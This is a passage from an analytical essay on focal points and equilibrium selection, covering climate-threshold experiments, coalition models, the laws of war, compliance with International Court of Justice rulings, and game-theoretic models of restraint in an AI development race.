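For half of these groups, the tipping game had no extra cost, so full cooperation brought 10 in either game. Eleven of these 20 groups chose the tipping game immediately, and the other nine switched to it at the next vote. For the other half, the tipping game brought at most 8. All 20 of these groups started with the prisoner's dilemma, and ten never left it, although contributions in that game fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the last. Groups that tried the costly tipping game were contributing fully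 by the end of every phase they played it in.

Groups that cooperated fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma were the most likely to stay in it, so they ended up worse off. A typical player from a group that stayed would still recommend the game to newcomers and "wish them a more cooperative group than the one I had". Governments made a similar mistake with tankers. They spent more than 50 years trying to make discharge limits work before turning to equipment rules, according to Barrett and Dannenberg.

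The votes also seem to have served as a selection device. Voting for the tipping game makes sense only if you expect the others to contribute, in which case you should contribute too. The remaining 20 groups had to play both games before their first vote. Five of them failed to coordinate in the tipping game and never chose it afterward, whereas no group that had voted for the game failed. The votes may not explain the whole difference, because groups that voted for the tipping game may already have been more optimistic.

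### Steering countries toward one stable coalition

Some treaties can't use port access or trade. In the standard theory, which *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* summarizes, a coalition of countries is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Several coalitions may be stable in the same situation. Ecchia and Mariotti (1997), in *Coalition Formation in International Environmental Agreements and the Role of Institutions*, argue that an international institution can then steer countries toward the best one, even if it has no enforcement power.

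In one of their examples, three countries each choose whether to curb emissions or pollute.

| Countries that pollute | Payoff to each polluter | Payoff to each country that curbs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 6 |
| One | 8 | 4 |
| Two | 5 | 1 |
| Three | 2 | – |

A country that takes the others' choices as fixed always does better by polluting. But Ecchia and Mariotti assume that the countries negotiate. Any country or group can announce a change, the others can respond, and the countries receive payoffs only when no country or group wants to make another change. The countries also look ahead to where their announcements will lead.

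Under these rules, it is never stable for all three to pollute. It is stable for all three to curb emissions, or for two to curb them while the third pollutes. The other two tolerate the free rider because they get 4 each if they do and only 2 each if both retaliate. An institution could direct attention to the outcome in which all three curb emissions and get 6 each.

A stronger temptation to pollute can help countries cooperate. In another example, if one of three countries free rides, the other two get payoffs of 1 each by curbing emissions and 2 each by polluting. Their threat to retaliate by polluting is therefore credible, and the only stable outcome is for all three to curb emissions. Ecchia and Mariotti suggest that institutions could use this effect by choosing which issues to negotiate together or by influencing how governments see the consequences of failure.

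The argument is consistent with the earlier result that no signal can produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because the players there moved only once, whereas here others can respond to every move before it takes effect. Ecchia and Mariotti acknowledge that some real moves are irreversible. Talks among all the countries at once may also be impractical, and if only pairs of countries can make joint moves in the second example, universal pollution also becomes stable.

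Members can also pressure their institutions, and two institutions with overlapping mandates may fail to coordinate. A more basic limit is that the institution is not a player in the model. The model shows that countries may have several stable agreements to choose from, but not that they would follow advice about which to choose. Laboratory subjects often ignored advice that favored someone else.

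### A danger line that everyone knows

If cutting emissions by a certain amount would prevent a catastrophe, and everyone knows the amount, a country whose free riding would push the world over the threshold also harms itself. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, says that "nature herself enforces" such an agreement, so the treaty only has to coordinate the countries. This is closer to pure selection than the tanker rules were, because the treaty does not need to penalize anyone.

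Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for emission cuts, although the instructions never mentioned the climate. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

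If each student buys 15 chips, the group reaches the target of 150, and each student spends €6, receives €7.50 and ends up with €12.50. A student who buys nothing while the others buy 15 each saves the €6, but the group falls short, and the student ends up with 11 + 6.75 − 15 = €2.75. Everyone buying 15 chips is therefore an equilibrium. So is everyone buying nothing, because a single student can buy only 20 chips, too few to prevent the loss. Each student then ends up €4 in debt, which the experimenters covered from a separate payment of €20.

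Eight of the ten groups reached 150. In each of the other two, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the target was certain but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

The results were very different when the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The average group bought 77. Only one group in ten bought more than 100, and it still had a 93% chance of catastrophe. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three groups reduced the risk, but none to below 80%.

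When the threshold was certain, the students used their messages to coordinate. Of those who also knew the size of the loss, 83% proposed a target of exactly 150 chips, and 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, they proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but mainly to get others to contribute, and only 18% kept their pledges. All the groups could exchange messages, so the experiment doesn't show how much the messages helped. Groups of ten with a threshold of 150 might have settled on 15 chips each without them.

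### Why uncertainty brings back free riding

If a group has bought exactly 150 chips and needs every one, a student who withholds a chip saves €1 and loses €15. Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide. Each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1/R. If the loss is X, the chip is worth X/R to its buyer, plus the direct benefit b. Paying the price c is worthwhile only if

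X/R + b ≥ c, or R ≤ X/(c − b).

With a loss of €15, a price of €1 and a benefit of 5 cents, R can be at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, which Barrett and Dannenberg call the dividing line.

For a range from 100 to 200, an extra chip is worth 15 + 5 = 20 cents to its buyer. It is worth €2 to the ten members combined, so they would do best together by buying all 200. But a self-interested student won't pay €1 to get 20 cents. Without the €1 chips, the group can buy at most 100, which is not enough to reduce the risk at all. Each 10-cent chip then returns only 5 cents, so the only equilibrium left is to buy nothing.

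Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three narrower ranges to the two thresholds they had already studied. The table covers 50 groups of ten students.

| Threshold (chips) | Value to its buyer of one more chip in the range | Average bought | Kept their pledges | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
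| 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 groups safe |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 154 | 80% | 4 groups safe, 6 with a 20–70% risk |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117 | 55% | Catastrophe in every group |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 113 | 46% | Catastrophe in every group |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77 | 18% | 9 groups certain of catastrophe, 1 with a 93% risk |

Cooperation broke down as the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicted. When the range was wide, students still bought far more than the predicted zero, but not enough to be safe. The groups with the 145–155 range are the most informative about coordination. The safe total of 155 does not divide evenly among ten people, so some had to buy more than others, yet the groups averaged almost 154.

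### How precise the science has to be

The inequality implies that an agreement can rely on a danger line only if each party's loss from crossing it is at least the net cost of one more unit of restraint multiplied by the number of units over which the line might lie. The parties need to know fairly precisely how much restraint will prevent the catastrophe, but they can be uncertain about how bad it would be, as long as they expect it to be bad enough.

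Coordination can withstand more uncertainty when the potential catastrophe is larger. If the loss in the experiment had been €95 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been 100 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been a coordination problem. Barrett was therefore too strict when he told Climate Central that countries have an incentive to do too little unless the uncertainty falls to nearly zero.

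The uncertainty about climate thresholds, however, is large. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets have a critical threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Governments control only their emissions, and it is also uncertain how emissions affect concentrations and how concentrations affect temperature. AI developers may have a similar problem, because they don't know at what level of capability serious danger begins (see "Models of the AI race in which racing and restraint are both stable").

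Negotiators cannot solve this problem by announcing a number. In 2009 the Copenhagen Accord recognized a 2°C limit on warming, but countries' pledges fell well short of what that required. A prominent target may help countries coordinate, but it doesn't create the penalty that made students keep their promises. If scientists expect 2.1°C to be only slightly worse than 2°C, a country whose emissions cause the difference loses little.

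Even a vague warning may help, since groups in experiments cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. But reducing the uncertainty does not necessarily increase cooperation steadily. In Magdeburg, narrowing the range from 30 chips to 20 made little difference, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 had a large effect. Scientists hope to detect early warning signs of an approaching climate threshold, which could narrow the range enough to have a similar effect. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that such signs may be false or never appear, and that if they do appear, it may be too late to cut emissions enough.

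## The laws of war and the rulings of the International Court of Justice

The limits on violence in war exist because governments agreed on them, unlike a climate threshold, which exists in nature and which a treaty can only identify. States that are already fighting have little to fear from breaking these limits except the enemy's response. Even so, Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, notes that states have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, though they have generally ignored the limits on targeting civilians. The rules on prisoners of war have worked in some cases and failed in others.

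### A written common conjecture

In Morrow's account, a pattern of behavior lasts only if each side is doing the best it can given what the other does, and both share a "common conjecture", an understanding of which equilibrium they are playing. Long experience can create this understanding, but states that have just gone to war may have no such experience with each other. Governments therefore write the understanding down beforehand, in treaties that they negotiate in public and then ratify. The law fails if one side openly rejects the understanding, or if the states that share it would still gain by breaking it.

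A treaty helps first by defining violations. When enemies disagree about what counts as a violation, each can regard its own violence as lawful punishment and the other's as a new crime. In June 1945 American bombers destroyed 22% of the buildings in Fukuoka, Japan. On August 15, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, Japanese officers there beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. They acted under a 1942 law that made air raids on Japan a crime punishable by death. An American-run commission later convicted 25 officers of murdering these and other prisoners.

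Once states agree on what a violation is, they can also agree on when retaliation is justified. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned poison gas in war, but Britain, France and several others ratified it on the understanding that it would not protect an enemy who used gas first. Each side could then expect the other to answer gas with gas, and neither used it on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation also deterred the use of gas without the treaty. Neither Japan nor the United States had ratified the protocol, and Japan used gas against China, which could not retaliate with gas, but hardly ever against American forces.

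Ratification also helps to screen out states that are unwilling to comply. A government that plans to kill its prisoners has less reason to join a treaty if joining would make its enemies retaliate more readily for the killings. If some of these governments stay out, other states can treat a refusal to ratify as a warning. The screen is imperfect because a government can ratify in the hope of exploiting an enemy that expects it to comply, much as a developer that intends to race can promise restraint.

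### One battlefield, three outcomes

Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, shows how the same soldiers can end up honoring the rules or ignoring them. The model pairs soldiers from two armies at random. Each soldier either honors the rules or violates them, for example by killing an enemy who tries to surrender. If both honor the rules, each gets 0, and if both violate them, each gets −1. If only one honors them, that soldier gets V and the violator gets T − t, where T is the temptation and t is the violator's personal cost of committing an atrocity. This cost varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the soldiers in each army.

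Suppose T is 0.1 and V is −1.4. A soldier who thinks a share x of the enemy will violate the rules expects −1.4x from honoring them and (1 − x)(0.1 − t) − x from violating them. Violating them is better when

t < 0.1 + 0.4x/(1 − x).

| Share of the enemy expected to violate | Share of soldiers who then violate |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 70% or more | 100% |

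The game has three symmetric equilibria, in which soldiers expect 20%, 50% or 100% of the enemy to commit violations and those expectations prove correct. If soldiers expect less than 50%, actual violations fall toward 20%, and if they expect more, fear leads everyone to commit them. Morrow stresses that nobody in this game is retaliating. Soldiers care only about what the enemy will do this time, so a treaty can keep violations rare by convincing both armies that fewer than half of the enemy will commit them. But if V were −1.6, the only equilibrium would be the one in which everyone commits violations, and no treaty could help just by changing expectations.

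Governments can also discipline their own troops. In Morrow's second model, a government sets a probability of catching offenders, each of whom then loses 1. When T is 0.1, a 10% chance of punishment deters even soldiers with no scruples, provided the enemy honors the rules. But monitoring costs money, and every arrest deprives the army of a soldier, so the government monitors only where detection is cheap. This helps explain why compliance varies by issue, since senior commanders decide whether to use gas, while thousands of frightened soldiers decide whether to accept a surrender, often with no officer watching.

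A third model covers governments, which may order violations to win battles. The side closer to victory is more tempted to do so, because each battle it wins is worth more to it. Morrow treats the laws of war as a set of interdependent equilibria across all three games. For instance, if a government punishes its own offenders, the enemy has reason to see the killing of prisoners as a crime by individuals rather than a policy that calls for retaliation. Since several such sets are possible, states benefit from agreeing publicly on one.

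### The record from 1899 to 1991

Morrow tested these ideas in the book *Order within Anarchy* (2014), using data on every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion in 1899 to the Gulf War in 1991. For each pair of enemies in a war, such as the United States and Japan, the data contain ratings of how well each side complied with the laws of war in nine areas, including prisoners, civilians, chemical and biological weapons, and conduct at sea. The ratings have four levels, from no compliance to full compliance.

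According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review by the legal scholar Adam Chilton, Morrow found that two enemies were more likely to show restraint if both had ratified the relevant treaty. When restraint failed between such enemies, violations by one side were also more likely to lead to violations by the other. The second finding is better evidence for the theory than the first. If ratification only showed which governments were humane, those governments should have been no quicker to answer one atrocity with another. The finding makes more sense if joint ratification gives both sides the same idea of what deserves a response.

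In the Second World War, about 4% of the Western soldiers in German prison camps died, or roughly 100,000 men, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners, or more than three million. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, and the Soviet Union had not. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of ratification, because the Nazi leadership regarded the war in the east as a racial war of annihilation and would probably have starved Soviet prisoners even if the Soviet Union had ratified the treaties. The Allies were also less willing to take prisoners in the Pacific than in Europe. Japan had signed the 1929 convention on prisoners but never ratified it.

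Chilton admired the book's method but found the tests hard to follow. Morrow lists seven hypotheses in the theory chapter, six questions in the accessible version of the data chapter and five in the technical version. He also begins the analysis by separating democracies from other states, a distinction the theory does not use. These complaints about presentation are fair, but they don't show that the main results are wrong.

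A more serious objection is that ratification no longer distinguishes the willing from the unwilling, because virtually every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and a decision to ratify made decades ago becomes weaker evidence of a government's current intentions. Part of the theory still holds, because a universal treaty can define violations and justify a response to them. States can also reveal their intentions by leaving a treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the ban on anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Civil wars are a harder problem for the theory, since rebels take no part in negotiating these treaties. Most wars are now civil wars, and Morrow's data exclude them.

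Chilton argues that negotiating a treaty on a new subject, such as drones or cyberattacks, would reveal which limits each state is ready to accept, but that pressuring reluctant states to ratify it would make their ratification less informative. The same would apply to a treaty on AI, so a long list of signatories would be reassuring only if some governments could comfortably have refused. Chilton also doubts that the theory extends to climate or human rights treaties, where a state that suffers no direct harm from a violation has little reason to retaliate.

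### Court rulings as focal points

The laws of war apply the same rules to both sides, but a court ruling on a disputed border usually favors one side, so the loser needs a reason to accept it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the main court of the United Nations and hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Its judgments are binding, but it cannot enforce them. The winner can appeal to the UN Security Council, but the Council has never taken action to enforce a judgment (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang 2025, *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*).

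Ginsburg and McAdams (2004) argued in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* that a ruling can work as a focal point, chiefly in disputes that resemble chicken. Suppose two neighboring states claim the same land, and each would rather give it up than fight a war over it. If the court publicly awards the land to one of them, the winner will expect the loser to give way, and the loser will expect the winner to stand firm, so the loser's best response is to give way. The students in McAdams and Nadler's experiment reacted to a spinner in much the same way.

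A court can also resolve disagreements about facts or about what an accepted rule means, as McAdams argued in *The Expressive Power of Adjudication*. For example, many former colonies accept the borders they inherited but disagree about where those borders ran. Two such states may each believe that the other is trespassing and will back down. A ruling on where the border ran removes the reason for both to stand firm.

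*Adjudication and the International Order* argues that a ruling can influence even a state that rejects it, because the ruling changes what other governments regard as permissible and how they are likely to react. A ruling also has more influence if the court seems fair. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, proposes that justice can single out one equilibrium among several, and so guide even selfish players.

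### The Aouzou Strip

Libya and Chad fought for years over the Aouzou Strip, 114,000 square kilometers of desert along their border. Libya had occupied it since 1973. *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (Paulson 2004) cites works reporting that debt and falling oil prices had left Libya much less able to pay for the war by the late 1980s. In 1989 the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the ICJ if they couldn't settle it within a year. Libya may have expected to win, because it had fared comparatively well in two earlier cases there.

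Libya argued that no treaty had fixed the border and that the area was historically Libyan. Chad relied on a 1955 treaty between Libya and France, which then ruled Chad. In February 1994 the court decided by 16 votes to 1 that the treaty had fixed the border and that the whole strip belonged to Chad.

Libya did not obey immediately. Radio stations reported that month that Libya was reinforcing the strip and had ruled out withdrawal. In March it announced that it was prepared to leave, and the two governments agreed on a timetable. In May the Security Council sent a small group of observers, who could confirm the withdrawal but had no power to compel it. The last Libyan troops left by the end of that month.

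The version of chicken used earlier suggests how the ruling could have had this effect. In that game, a player does better to yield once the chance that the opponent will stand firm exceeds 40%. Before the ruling, each government could hope that the other would tire first. Afterward, it was hard to imagine a Chadian government accepting less than the court had awarded, and Libya had to plan on that basis.

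Other pressures also pushed Libya to comply. It was under UN sanctions over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, and complying was an easy way to look respectable. But these pressures existed before the 1994 ruling, and it was the ruling that determined where the border should be. Libya withdrew within four months. Libyan publications kept printing maps that put the strip inside Libya, so although the judgment changed what Libya did, it may not have changed what Libya thought it deserved.

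A focal point has to cover the whole dispute. In 1962 the ICJ awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia, and Thailand withdrew its forces, but the judgment did not settle the surrounding border. The two countries fought near the temple between 2008 and 2011. In June 2025 Cambodia proposed sending four other disputed areas to the court, according to The Nation Thailand's *Are ICJ rulings legally binding, and enforceable?* (2025). Fighting broke out along the border the following month. McGill International Review's *The Limits of the International Court of Justice in the Thailand-Cambodia Dispute* suggests that Thailand prefers ambiguity, because a new ruling could make contested land clearly Cambodian and rule out informal arrangements. A state that expects to lose may avoid a ruling because it would work as a focal point.

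### How often states obey

*Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) gives the most detailed count of compliance with rulings on border disputes. It covers every such ruling by the ICJ and its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, up to May 2007, and counts a case as compliance only if both sides accepted and carried out the decision. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) gives figures for arbitration, in which states usually choose judges for a single dispute.

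| Decisions | Number | Complied with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territorial rulings, 1923–2005 | 16 | 16 (one after an appeal) |
| Maritime rulings, 1951–1993 | 10 | 10 (two after an appeal) |
| River rulings, 1929–1997 | 3 | 2 |
| Arbitrations with a known result, 1794–1989 | 220 | 206 |

States are coded as complying with 28 of the 29 court rulings, or 97%, and compliance was common among dictatorships as well as democracies. But the coding is generous. It counts Iceland as complying with two 1974 rulings on fishing rights, whereas the legal scholar Constanze Schulte listed that dispute among the few in which a state openly defied the court. Counting both rulings as failures lowers the total to 26 out of 29, or 90%. The coding also counts El Salvador and Honduras as complying with a 1992 border ruling, although Honduras complained ten years later that nobody had yet marked out any of the areas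 the court had divided. The arbitration figure of 94% is even less certain, because another 247 arbitrations have no recorded result. If the losers ignored all of them, the rate would be 44%.

Compliance is lower when the court's judgments on all subjects are counted. Garay and colleagues cite Paulson's estimate that states fully complied with 80% of decisions between 1946 and 1987 but only 60% from 1987 to 2004. The later figure covers 14 final judgments, so one case changes it by about seven percentage points. Recent judgments also look worse because some states comply late. Three judgments were too new to assess when a scholar reviewed the record in 1987, and Paulson found that the parties had since carried out all three.

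States obey the court's temporary orders, known as provisional measures, only about half the time. The court issued eight of these in the year to July 2024, compared with ten in its first fifty years. Russia ignored an order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The focal point theory explains this fairly well. A government that prefers to continue a war whatever its opponent does is not playing chicken, so the court's order gives it no new reason to stop.

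### Disputes that states can afford to lose

Posner and Yoo see international tribunals as useful for a limited range of problems, and argue that states will ignore judgments that run against their interests. On this view, governments submit only the disputes they are willing to lose, so a high compliance rate may reflect the selection of cases more than the influence of the court.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. The stronger state would win a war over it with probability 0.7, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. The stronger state then expects 0.6 from war and the weaker one expects 0.2, so both prefer to war any ruling that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 of the territory. The court can choose any division within that range. But if it divides the land equally, the stronger state will do better by ignoring the ruling and fighting. *Bargaining Power and the Arbitration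 and Adjudication of Territorial Claims* reports a similar pattern, in which states use legal procedures and comply with them only when they expect the ruling to reflect the balance of power.

The objection is strong against the claim that courts make states act against their interests, but much weaker against the focal point theory, which already assumes that both sides prefer losing to fighting. Two such states can still spend decades waiting for each other to concede, as Libya and Chad did. We can't tell from the compliance rate how many of these disputes would have ended anyway. Posner and Yoo add that selection could work in the opposite direction, if states take their most sensitive disputes to the courts they trust most.

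A ruling can also help governments at home. *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance* (2002) finds that governments tend to commit to arbitration when domestic politics prevents them from negotiating concessions themselves. A leader who could not give up land in a negotiation may be able to blame the judges for its loss. *Why Comply* (Jones 2012) includes the need for a definitive solution among the reasons for compliance since 1986. But domestic law can also make compliance harder. *Resistance to territorial and maritime delimitation judgments* (Arévalo Ramírez 2021) describes growing resistance in Latin America, where some constitutions define the national territory. Colombia, whose dispute with Nicaragua was still pending when Mitchell and Hensel made their count, lost a large area of sea in 2012 and declared that it could not apply the judgment without a treaty.

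Posner and Yoo conclude that states should prefer tribunals whose judges depend on the parties, because independent judges are more likely to follow their own ideals. One of their examples is the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which has resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims. However, part of Iran's frozen assets went into an account reserved for paying awards, so Americans who won awards did not have to rely on Iran to comply. Ginsburg (2005), in *International Judicial Lawmaking*, replies that Posner and Yoo consider only how well courts resolve disputes, and that independence helps courts develop the law. Developing the law also matters for coordination, because a clear precedent can settle later disputes before anyone goes to court.

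Garay and colleagues propose a different remedy. They argue that states owe compliance with ICJ judgments to the whole international community, which would entitle any state to take countermeasures against a loser that refuses to comply. If many states did so, the loser's payoffs would change, and the court would no longer rely on expectations alone.

### Agreeing to cooperate but not on the terms

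A border ruling ends a conflict over which equilibrium to choose. The same conflict arises when states negotiate an agreement they all want but on different terms. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that power usually decides such conflicts. For example, governments had strong reasons to coordinate their use of radio frequencies, since signals on the same frequency interfere. They could do so in many ways, each of which favored some countries over others. Powerful states could decide who took part in the talks, act first or link the issue to others. Weaker states did best where powerful states needed their cooperation to avoid interference.

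In the 1998 article cited earlier, James Fearon divided cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over which agreement to adopt, and each may hold out in the hope that the other will concede. They then have to enforce the agreement themselves, usually through reciprocity. When states care more about the future, enforcement is easier because they have more to lose by cheating. But bargaining is harder, because the lasting benefits of a better deal give them more reason to hold out.

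Suppose two states can choose between two permanent agreements. Each agreement gives one state 9 a year and the other 3, and both get nothing until one concedes. Let r be the annual rate at which they discount the future, and h the yearly rate at which each expects the other to concede. Waiting a little longer costs a state the 3 a year it could have by conceding, and offers a chance of gaining an extra 6 a year forever, which is worth 6/r today. In the equilibrium where both are willing to wait, these balance:

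h × 6/r = 3, so h = r/2.

Either side may concede first, so the average delay is 1/(2h), or 1/r years. States that discount the future at 10% a year wait 10 years on average, and more patient states that discount it at 5% wait 20. Each state expects to gain no more by waiting than by conceding immediately.

A court or mediator that picked one of the agreements at random would end the delay and raise each side's expected payoff from an average of 3 a year to 6. If the agreements gave 7 and 5 instead, the states would settle in two years on average at the 10% rate, and a random choice would raise their expected payoff only from 5 to 6. So a selection device is most valuable when the agreements differ most, but that is also when the loser has most reason to resent the choice. In the Istanbul experiment, players disobeyed unfavorable recommendations much more often when the gap between the prizes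 was large. AI developers who both want restraint could also lose years to delay if they disagree about who should give up more.

This fits a qualification in Garrett and Weingast's theory of constructed focal points, which they expected to matter more when the possible agreements differ little in who gains and the parties are similarly powerful. Their main example, mutual recognition of product rules, goes back to a 1979 European Court of Justice ruling on cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur that Germany had barred from sale because it contained too little alcohol. Governments had been trying to write common standards product by product, and the ruling gave them a simple principle that covered most goods at once. It also gave them a standard for judging each other's trade barriers, much as the laws of war let enemies agree on what counts as a violation.

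A treaty can play this part without a court. In *Beyond Credible Commitments* (2020), Lauge Poulsen argues that early investment treaties served more as focal points, giving governments an agreed standard to refer to when they negotiated over a dispute, than as a way for governments to bind themselves not to seize foreign companies' property, which is how many scholars explain them. The first, between West Germany and Pakistan in 1959, did not let investors bring claims themselves. Later treaties did, and in 1990 arbitrators ordered a government, Sri Lanka, to compensate an investor under one for the first time.

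## Models of the AI race in which racing and restraint are both stable

A treaty or a ruling can select an outcome only if more than one outcome is stable. In the running example, whether the two AI developers had more than one stable outcome depended on payoffs chosen for easy arithmetic. Several researchers have tried to derive the payoffs from features of the race, such as how dangerous the technology is, how much the winner gains and how far ahead the leader is. They disagree about whether joint restraint can be stable, largely because they make different assumptions about a catastrophe that would harm both sides.

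### How a shared danger changes the game

When racing alone pays 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt if racing by either developer creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs both developers 15 and cancels every other payoff. A developer that races alone then averages 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3, which is less than the 4 from joint restraint, so restraint is the best response to restraint. Racing is still the best response to racing, because if B races, the danger exists whatever A does, and A averages 0.3 by racing too and −1.5 by holding back. Restraint is therefore the better choice for a developer only if it is at least about 64% confident that the other will hold back.

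An August 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes this argument in general form. Winning the race with an AI that the winner can control is worth W, and losing to such an AI costs W. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides then get D, a large negative number that stands for doom. If neither side builds, both get 0. Building alone therefore brings (1 − q)W + qD on average, and restraint is the best response to restraint when this is no more than 0, or

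q ≥ W/(W + |D|).

The crossover probability of doom is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the crossover but becomes a stag hunt above it, because building remains the best response to building unless doom is certain.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligent AI and "firing" it are the same act. The victim of a secret project would have no chance to retaliate, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well over 50%. But the crossover doesn't depend on retaliation, because the builder's deterrent is the risk that its own system destroys it. That risk has to exceed 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

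The same payoffs show how much trust restraint requires. If a side believes with probability p that the other will hold back, holding back is worthwhile when

p ≥ (1 − q)W/(q|D|).

If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence is 100% when the chance of doom is 10% (the crossover), 63% when it is 15%, and 44% when it is 20%. The post concludes that above the crossover a treaty does not, strictly speaking, need enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

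It also notes, correctly, that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. But the required confidence does depend on it. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a side that put the chance of doom at 20% would need to be 62% confident instead of 44%. Fear of defeat can therefore make the restraint equilibrium much harder to reach, even though it can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

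A reader of the post questioned whether decision-makers see doom as 9 times as bad. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. For someone who values winning and avoiding doom about equally, the crossover is back at 50%.

### Pacing the frontier

The post treats the race as a single decision. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between zero and a fixed maximum. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at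 any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The danger continues during a pause if the frontier is still above the threshold.

A firm that advances its capability at full speed raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh study two strategies. Under racing, a firm always develops at full speed. Under pacing, tied firms at the safety threshold advance as fast as it does. If they are slightly above it, they stop until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader slows down if that is in its interest.

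In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

For example, suppose a firm's own progress at full speed adds 20% a year to its profits, its rival's progress at full speed subtracts 10%, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. The table gives the value of each path, in years of current profit, for firms that discount future profits at 30% a year and start level with each other at the safety threshold.

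| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What is stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 4.0 | 4.4 | Only racing |
| 7.5% | 4.0 | 3.6 | Racing and pacing |
| 12.5% | 4.0 | 3.1 | Only pacing |

At the lower cutoff, both firms racing is worth the same to them as both pacing. Racing makes their profits grow by 10% a year instead of 5%, and a 5% risk of losing everything cancels that gain. Below the cutoff, both racing is worth more, and threats can't make pacing last. A firm that races alone sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same risk as if both raced and earns at least as much. No punishment can therefore leave it worse off than if both raced.

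The upper cutoff is a risk of 10%, above which the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival always races. If the leader matches the pace of safety for a year, it avoids one year of risk but gives up half a year of progress, which reduces its profits by 10% from then on.

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. If they are level and only one slows down, the other sets the frontier and the danger is as great as before. A selection device could matter in this range. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, the profit a firm loses each year because its rival races instead of pacing. If firms did not take profits from each other, the cutoffs would coincide and the range would disappear.

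Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because firms give up less growth by staying safe. If safety advanced at 90% of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would be 1% and 2% a year. But when the danger starts at zero and rises with the frontier's distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable however close safety progress comes to the maximum speed.

A call to slow down may also fail because it comes too late, even if every firm would have followed it earlier. Suppose the risk is 7.5% and the firms are level but already above the threshold. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's equations for this example shows that the firms will stop and wait for safety to catch up only if that takes no more than about ten months. If it takes longer, they race, because the delay and the continuing danger outweigh what they gain by waiting. If they discounted the future at 15% a year, the limit would be about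 two years.

In this model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be stable at lower levels of risk. On the other hand, a lead in the model brings steadily higher profits but never final victory, the outcome many people fear most about the race.

### How hidden progress undermines pacing

In the basic model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Real developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which a new capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

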